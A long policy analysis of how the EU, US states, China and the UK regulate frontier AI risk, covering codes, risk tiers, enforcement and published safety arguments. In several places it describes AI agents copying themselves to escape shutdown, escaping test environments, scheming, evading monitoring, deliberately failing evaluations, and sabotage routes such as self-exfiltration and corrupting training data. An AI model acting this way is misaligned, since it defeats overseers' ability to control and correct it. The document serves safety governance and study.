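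Suppose a company's staff can shut down an AI agent when a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor and the shutdown command both work, and the staff respond within their target of 20 minutes, but the agent needs only five minutes to copy itself to another server. A list of component failures would omit this danger because no component has failed, but an analysis of the shutdown command would include it as a case where the command comes too late.

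Mylius found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggests using it alongside capability thresholds and tests. A modeller can use it to decide which steps to include, but it does not provide probabilities for them.

Developers might eventually be able to estimate some of these probabilities from incidents. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, a developer could start counting how many times its agents leave their test environments per thousand hours of work, which would give a rate for an early step in a loss-of-control scenario. Experts would still have to estimate the probability of later steps, such as an agent resisting a determined attempt to shut it down, and they would have no past cases to check their estimates against.

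## How the EU's rules use risk identification and modelling, 2024 to 2026

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required developers of the most capable models to assess risks such as loss of control, even though nobody yet knows how to estimate them well. The Act contains little about method. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter sets out a procedure from the first list of risks to the decision to release.

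### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act defines risk by probability and severity, as safety engineers do, but "systemic risk" is a narrower term. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
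- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", for example through the companies that build products on a model and the people who use those products.

In the earlier example, a model helps an untrained person attack a hospital. The risk meets the first condition if only the most capable models can do this. An attack on one hospital would hardly affect the EU market, but a model on sale to millions of people might let thousands of them attack any poorly protected hospital, which could meet the other two conditions.

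Because the first condition compares a model with the most advanced ones, a risk can stop being systemic without getting any smaller. A model that gives dangerous help with hacking in 2026 may be far behind the best models by 2029, but that help could still endanger a hospital with old machines. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a September 2026 copy of the law, has the same definition, so the EU's July 2026 amendments did not change it.

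The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a law firm's summary. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each manage 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach that threshold in about 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

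The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties. It must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. RGPD's *Article 55* extends the second duty to risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use,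 and the inclusion of development became important after the incidents of summer 2026.

### The Code's legal standing and its signatories

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with these duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, according to *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision. A European standard would carry more legal weight than the Code, because the law would presume that a company meeting the standard had complied.

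In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta rejected the Code (Outlook Business, 2025), so it would have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The list does not show which of the 21 signed the safety chapter, because the Commission makes that chapter optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

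### Four compulsory risks, and the search for others

Measure 2.1 of the safety chapter tells a provider how to draw up its list of systemic risks. The list must include the four in Appendix 1.4:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier to design, obtain or release a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
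- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each person.

The provider must then look for other risks of the five overlapping types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It must also draw on the appendix's examples, which include major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, the concentration of power, and sexual images made without consent.

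For each candidate, the provider considers what could cause it. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources in three groups.

| Group of sources | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (what the model can do) | 14 | Hacking, persuasion, long-term planning, recognising a test, automating AI research |
| Propensities (what it tends to do) | 10 | Discriminatory bias, making things up, resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other models |
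| Affordances and context (what it has access to, and where people use it) | 13 | Tools, number of users, level of human oversight, how easily somebody could steal it or remove its safeguards |

Suppose a provider wonders whether its chatbot makes lonely people so dependent on it that they withdraw from friends and family. This is a possible risk to public mental health, so it belongs on the first list of candidate risks. The provider would look at user complaints, research on similar chatbots, and any warnings from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) or its scientific panel. The likely sources of the risk are the model's persuasiveness, its tendency to flatter and its number of users.

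The provider then has to decide whether the risk is systemic, which depends mostly on the Act's first condition, that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If people become just as attached to much weaker chatbots, the provider can drop the risk. If the model's greater skill at conversation makes dependence much more common, the risk stays on the list and goes through the same analysis as the four compulsory ones.

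Providers therefore have some room to keep their list of risks short. The Code requires them to describe to the AI Office how they searched for risks (Measure 7.3) and to keep a record of their key decisions in case the Office asks for it (Measure 10.1). But they don't have to send a reason for each candidate risk they dropped, and without those reasons a reviewer can't easily tell a careful exclusion from an oversight.

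### From a scenario to a decision

The remaining steps apply to each risk on the list, such as loss of control for a model that works as a coding agent. The provider must already have a framework that sets out its acceptance criteria and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far (Measure 1.1).

The provider first writes risk scenarios (Measure 2.2). In one, the agent finds a flaw in its isolated environment and copies itself to a rented server. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate".

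Next, the provider gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as research, forecasts and records of past incidents (Measure 3.1). For other developers, the break-in at Hugging Face would be one such incident.

The provider then tests the model (Measure 3.2). Some tests must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. Appendix 3 requires testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenarios could, and to minimise the chance that the model underperforms on purpose. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the provider has looked for some and found none, or the model is no more dangerous than one that is already acceptable. Before the Code existed, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed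 76 experts, and between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the risk, that outside audits before release would be effective.

The provider uses the results to model how the scenario could lead to harm (Measure 3.3) and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm (Measure 3.4). The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for both steps but doesn't name any. This requirement is weak for loss of control, because the best available methods cannot yet produce reliable probabilities. A recital at the start of the chapter invokes the precautionary principle for cases where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. In those cases, providers should consider where current trends in AI development and use are heading.

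Under Measure 4.1, the provider compares the risk with its acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, the required capability tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may find ways around the safeguards.

For example, suppose the provider's tier begins where an agent escapes from a standard test environment in 20% of attempts, and its agent escapes in 12%. The provider expects better tools to raise the rate by half over the next year, to 18%. In the past, its testers have also missed enough that the true rate was a fifth higher than the measured one, which brings the figure to 21.6%. The agent measured well below the tier, but with a reasonable margin it counts as having reached it. (All these figures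 are invented.)

The provider chooses the 20% itself. It has to justify why its tiers keep each risk, and all the risks combined, acceptable. But the Code contains no limit like those aviation regulators set for aircraft, so two companies could follow the procedure equally carefully and accept very different levels of risk.

The provider may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2). A company that could not contain its agent would therefore have to solve the problem before training it further. It could add safeguards (Measure 5.1) or improve security (Measure 6.2), and would then repeat the assessment. After release, the provider must monitor the model and give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5). It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working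 days. CSET expects the Code to improve AI safety meaningfully if enough companies adopt it.

Appendix 2 lets a provider skip outside testing for a model, such as a smaller version of one already on sale, that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, raise no new scenarios and show no other sign of greater risk. This avoids needless repetition, but the reference model may never have gone through the procedure itself. It can be any model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think it unacceptable.

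### The Model Report compared with a safety case

The provider must send its conclusions to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The table compares this with a safety case for a British offshore platform.

| | Model Report | Offshore safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable (Measure 7.2) | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable |
| Evidence | Risk estimates, relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test (Measure 7.3) | Engineering analysis, tests and operating records |
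| Who accepts it | The provider | The Health and Safety Executive |
| When the regulator gets it | By the day of release, or up to 15 working days later (Measure 7.7) | Before the platform may operate |

The provider identifies in advance the conditions under which it expects its justification to fail, and these work like defeaters. If one of them comes true, the provider has to update the report (Measure 7.6). It also has to update the report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. These updates make the report similar to a dynamic safety case.

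The Code is more demanding than many early designs for AI safety cases in that it requires the provider to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the model at its full ability. This comparison shows how much of the claimed safety would be lost if somebody defeated the safeguards.

The argument can be much looser than in a safety case. The provider does not have to divide its main claim into smaller ones or explain why each test result supports the claim it is cited for. It has to explain in the framework why staying below a tier makes a risk acceptable, and show in the Model Report that a particular model stays below it. A reviewer checking the agent's 20% tier would need both documents. Outside evaluators test the model, but the Code does not require an independent reviewer to check the whole argument for flaws.

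The timing of the report matters more than its format. Unlike an offshore operator, a model provider that writes a poor report can still release its model. The AI Office may not see the full evidence until three weeks after release, if the company has sent an interim report with its main justification and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. The Office can intervene afterwards, but thousands of businesses may depend on the model by then.

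### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. For the EU, the document is the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office. OpenAI also wrote it to satisfy a Californian law. The document's definition of systemic risk includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework.

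OpenAI lists only the Code's four compulsory risks. It defines three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow situations set up to provoke it. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

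OpenAI's published framework does not fully match the Code on harmful manipulation. Measures 3.4 and 4.1 require an estimate of probability and severity, and measurable tiers, for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for the other three but says its work on manipulation is at an early stage. It refers to a risk tier for manipulation without publishing what it is. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may be a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. This may be true, since the same persuasive paragraph can be harmless or part of a covert campaign. That is a reason to choose different safeguards, but the Code would still require an estimate of the risk.

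The tiers for weapons are similarly incomplete, describing only biological and chemical threats although the compulsory category also covers radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI again cites the secrecy of nuclear weapons research. The Code partly provides for this difficulty by including substitute tests for classified material among its example test methods.

The cyber tiers are also out of date. Tier 3, the highest, has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said Astra had reached in September 2026. If OpenAI offers Astra in the EU, Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier above Tier 3, and the May document has none. OpenAI could add a fourth tier, but it would have to decide what capability would be worse than finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

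Some of these gaps may exist only in the summary, as the AI Office is entitled to the unredacted framework. The public can't check.

### Do the compulsory risks neglect fundamental rights?

The Code's four compulsory risks do not include violations of fundamental rights as such. The definition of harmful manipulation mentions these rights, but the Code relies on providers to identify the risks of discrimination, surveillance and invasions of privacy themselves. A company could therefore follow the Code without ever estimating how often its model discriminates, although discrimination is the harm that research documents mention most often.

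The Code requires every provider to search for risks to fundamental rights, one of its five types of risk, and to consider examples that include discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. It also lists discriminatory bias as a source of risk. If a serious incident infringes laws protecting fundamental rights, providers must report it within 15 days of learning that their model was involved (Measure 9.3). According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks when it described what providers must address.

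This answers the criticism that the Code ignores fundamental rights, but the Code still treats risks to those rights less strictly than the compulsory risks. A provider can decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk for its model, but it cannot exclude cyber offence. If it does include discrimination, it may use acceptance criteria other than measurable tiers where such tiers are unsuitable.

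Much of the difference comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Suppose employers use a model to rank job applications, and it marks down applicants with foreign names. Older and weaker models do the same, so the harm doesn't fit the definition, however many people it affects. The drafters of the Code could not easily have made assessing it compulsory without stretching that definition. A different harm to rights might qualify if only the most capable models can cause it, such as the assembly of a detailed profile of every person in a country from scattered data.

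The Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. These rules suit the job applicants' case better, because the harm depends on how an employer uses the ranking. But the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, so applicants have to rely on older laws until then. Other laws can also cover harms from generative AI. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material linked to its Grok tool appeared on the platform.

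### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. An industry executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects more orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks that having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

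The Office also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, as the people who led the drafting of the Code had recommended a year earlier. Companies that build products on another provider's model can file complaints about that provider. The complaints tool for the general public does not cover these duties, so outsiders can't use it to report a risk they think a provider has overlooked.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the 24th. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training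 data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

The Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

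The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg dates the approach to October. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. These gaps hinder risk identification as well as enforcement, because the Code relies on past incidents and near misses to reveal risks that a provider has overlooked.

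On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the replies had arrived on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty. The Commission is under political pressure from both sides. Civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), while President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

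Any legal case may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested. Lawyers were already disputing the Act's scope in October, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could therefore argue that an unreleased model was not covered by the Act when its agents escaped. This argument would be weaker for a model already on sale.

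The Commission could answer that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from development, and that those words would have little effect if the duty began only at release. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach that treats the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code supports this reading because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the companies' interpretation prevailed, the EU could still require a risk assessment before release, but it would have little power over the tests in which an unreleased model might escape.

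## What laws in the United States and elsewhere ask developers to assess, 2025 and 2026

Lawyers dispute whether the EU can act on a model that is still being tested. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is clearer on this point, because it covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter one the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

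A law can name the harms that developers must consider, prescribe how to assess those harms, or require a justified conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. Only the third requirement would call for something like a safety case. SB 53 names the harms precisely and prescribes a few steps, but leaves the conclusion to the developer. None of the laws described here requires a safety case by name.

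### The harms that California counts

Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
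- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The hospital attack from earlier falls outside this definition because the criminal directs the model himself and because an attack on one hospital is unlikely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If he instead told an AI agent to attack every hospital in the state, left it alone for a week, and 60 patients died, the law could apply, provided that a court treated the attacks as a single incident. But a model could help thousands of human hackers without creating a catastrophic risk in the law's sense. Harmful manipulation, which developers must assess under the EU's Code, is not on the law's list.

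The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). This sets a baseline for uplift that includes information found in textbooks, but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

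### What the developer has to write

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, protection against theft of the model, and risks from internal use, such as a model evading the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

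The developer chooses the method. The law requires it to describe how it sets thresholds, but does not set any thresholds, specify any tests, or require risk scenarios or probabilities. The developer must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, which arguably allows it to use none.

Developers are legally required to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with California law, but OpenAI's rule about halting development at the Critical level comes from its older Preparedness Framework. A court might have to decide whether the older document is also legally binding.

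A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report. If its framework allowed it, a developer could release a model that had crossed a threshold and still comply by reporting both facts.

Models can create risks long before release, for example when a company uses an agent to write most of its code. California's SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They could give officials an early warning, but the law does not let the Office demand the full assessment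 or stop a company from using the model.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Most of the incident types the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way. Developers may therefore never report a near miss to the state, even if other developers could learn a great deal from it.

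### Who would notice a violation?

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. The maximum penalty is also small. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $1 million per violation, or 0.0025% of its revenue, while the EU can fine it up to 3%.

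Tips from employees may be more useful than critics suggest. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to provide them with an anonymous internal channel. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test can therefore report a specific violation. But she can't use this law to report the company for choosing a poor test unless she has reason to believe that the danger is specific and substantial.

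New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which comes close to requiring a justified conclusion about the model's safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm summary Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law. The stated purpose of the final text, published by the New York State Senate, is "to create more transparency", and the text leaves safety partly to developers "taking due care".

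New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but drops the outside audit required in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Its main advantage over California's law is that the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the Act, so the department could in principle specify more of the assessment later.

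### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and its list of ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. It also requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

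Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois SB 315 as audits of developers' compliance programmes. This is closer to the text than the description in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, "safety audits of frontier AI models". Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about pathogens, and a new model answers 70%. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test, recorded the score honestly and followed its own rule. Unlike a reviewer of a safety case, the auditor doesn't have to ask whether 80% is too high or whether the questions reveal how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

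An audit of this kind could encourage vaguer frameworks, because a company that promises to test every model for 20 days can fail by stopping after 18, while one that promises "appropriate" testing will probably pass. But the frameworks are public, so customers and journalists can see which companies have promised little, and New York's regulator could set minimum requirements. Illinois's auditors must have access to people with technical expertise in model safety, and some may comment on weak thresholds even though the law does not require it.

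In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. A developer might still want an assessment, because if somebody sues over harm from a model, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, although the audit won't decide the case. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, auditors must register before selling the audits the law covers, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

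The New York penalties in the table come from the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

| Law | Risks named | Assessment required | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | The developer's own, under its published framework | No auditor; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
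| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Closely follows California | The developer's own, under its published framework | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | The developer's own, under its published framework | Independent auditor every year; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
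| California SB 813, criteria due by January 2028 | None | None; outside assessment is voluntary | A state agency approves the assessors | None for developers |
| California AB 1405, register due by January 2029 | None | None | A state agency can investigate auditors | Auditors can lose their registration and face referral to the Attorney General |

Illinois requires an outside reviewer to check compliance. California will approve outside reviewers who can judge risk, but it doesn't require anyone to use them. A state that combined the two approaches would have much of what an independent review of a safety case needs, but developers would still not have to write an argument for the reviewer to assess.

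### Will a federal law replace them?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the Commission has the power to displace state AI laws.

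Political pressure can stop a state bill without a statute. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a leading state senator that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it on 23 July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California. The original text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws above. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would let more protective state laws stand.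 The full text had not appeared by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Under the rewrite, somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. If the federal law required audits but gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's law would be stricter on reporting and weaker on audits. The length of any federal override is also in dispute. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). At a panel discussion on 1 December, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill still objected to a three-year clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

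Unless Congress passes the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the party will do about AI.

The federal government has obtained voluntary promises in the meantime. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures overlap with what Illinois will require, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not override state law.

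### China and the United Kingdom

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists a much wider range of harms than the American laws do. It is guidance drawn up under the direction of the country's internet regulator and has no penalties of its own. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, divides risks into three groups. The first comes from the technology itself, such as unreliable models and poisoned training data. The second comes from its use, including cyberattacks and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The third consists of wider "derivative" effects, such as disruption to employment, emotional dependence on chatbots and loss of human control.

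The framework also suggests grading a risk by where people use the system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. The risk that a chatbot encourages dependence could therefore be graded in China, though it would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A grade shows only how much attention a risk deserves, and the developer does not have to argue that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

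The British government pays for research on AI safety cases through its AI Security Institute, but no British law requires developers of the most capable models to write one. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on such models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. No British regulator can block the release of a general-purpose model the way the Health and Safety Executive can block an oil platform.

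## Safety arguments published for real models, and their outside reviews, 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published arguments that particular models they developed were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although no law yet requires them to. METR has reviewed most of Anthropic's arguments. It has so far agreed with each conclusion about the level of risk, but has often objected to the reasoning and in one case judged the evidence inadequate.

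### Google DeepMind's inability case

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which presents 16 tests of abilities a model would need for scheming. Five measure stealth, the ability to reason about human oversight and get around it. The other 11 measure situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and how people are using it, and to act on that knowledge.

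The tests support an inability argument with three steps:

1. A model needs both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming.
2. The tests are easier than scheming in real use, so a model that fails them would also fail at the real thing.
3. The model fails them.

An agent that manages a company's servers could keep a hidden copy of itself running only if it worked out where it was running, recognised that staff review its activity, and left nothing for them to find. A model that fails at one of these steps in a simple exercise is unlikely to manage all of them unaided.

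Phuong and colleagues found no concerning level of either ability in the leading models of the time. They concluded that a model with such results is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on the model's goals, which are much harder to determine than its abilities.

The obvious defeater is that a model might fail the tests on purpose. Low scores for situational awareness can't rule this out, because a model could fail those tests on purpose too, a circularity that Balesni and colleagues had warned about. The argument therefore needs other evidence. It also stops holding as soon as a model passes the tests.

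### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In October 2025, Anthropic published a broader argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The company wrote it as practice for obligations that its policy might later impose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of these models' own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

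METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine routes to a catastrophe that Anthropic considered. Seven start from a model working inside Anthropic or acting on its own, which might do deliberately poor safety research in general, sabotage particular safety projects, hide weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models, leak secrets, copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. The other two involve sabotage at other AI developers and in the decisions of major governments.

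For each route, Anthropic listed factors that reduce the risk. It also made three general claims that apply to all nine:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when somebody tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

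The first two claims are inability arguments. The third is about trustworthiness, so the pilot would still have had some support if one of the inability claims had failed.

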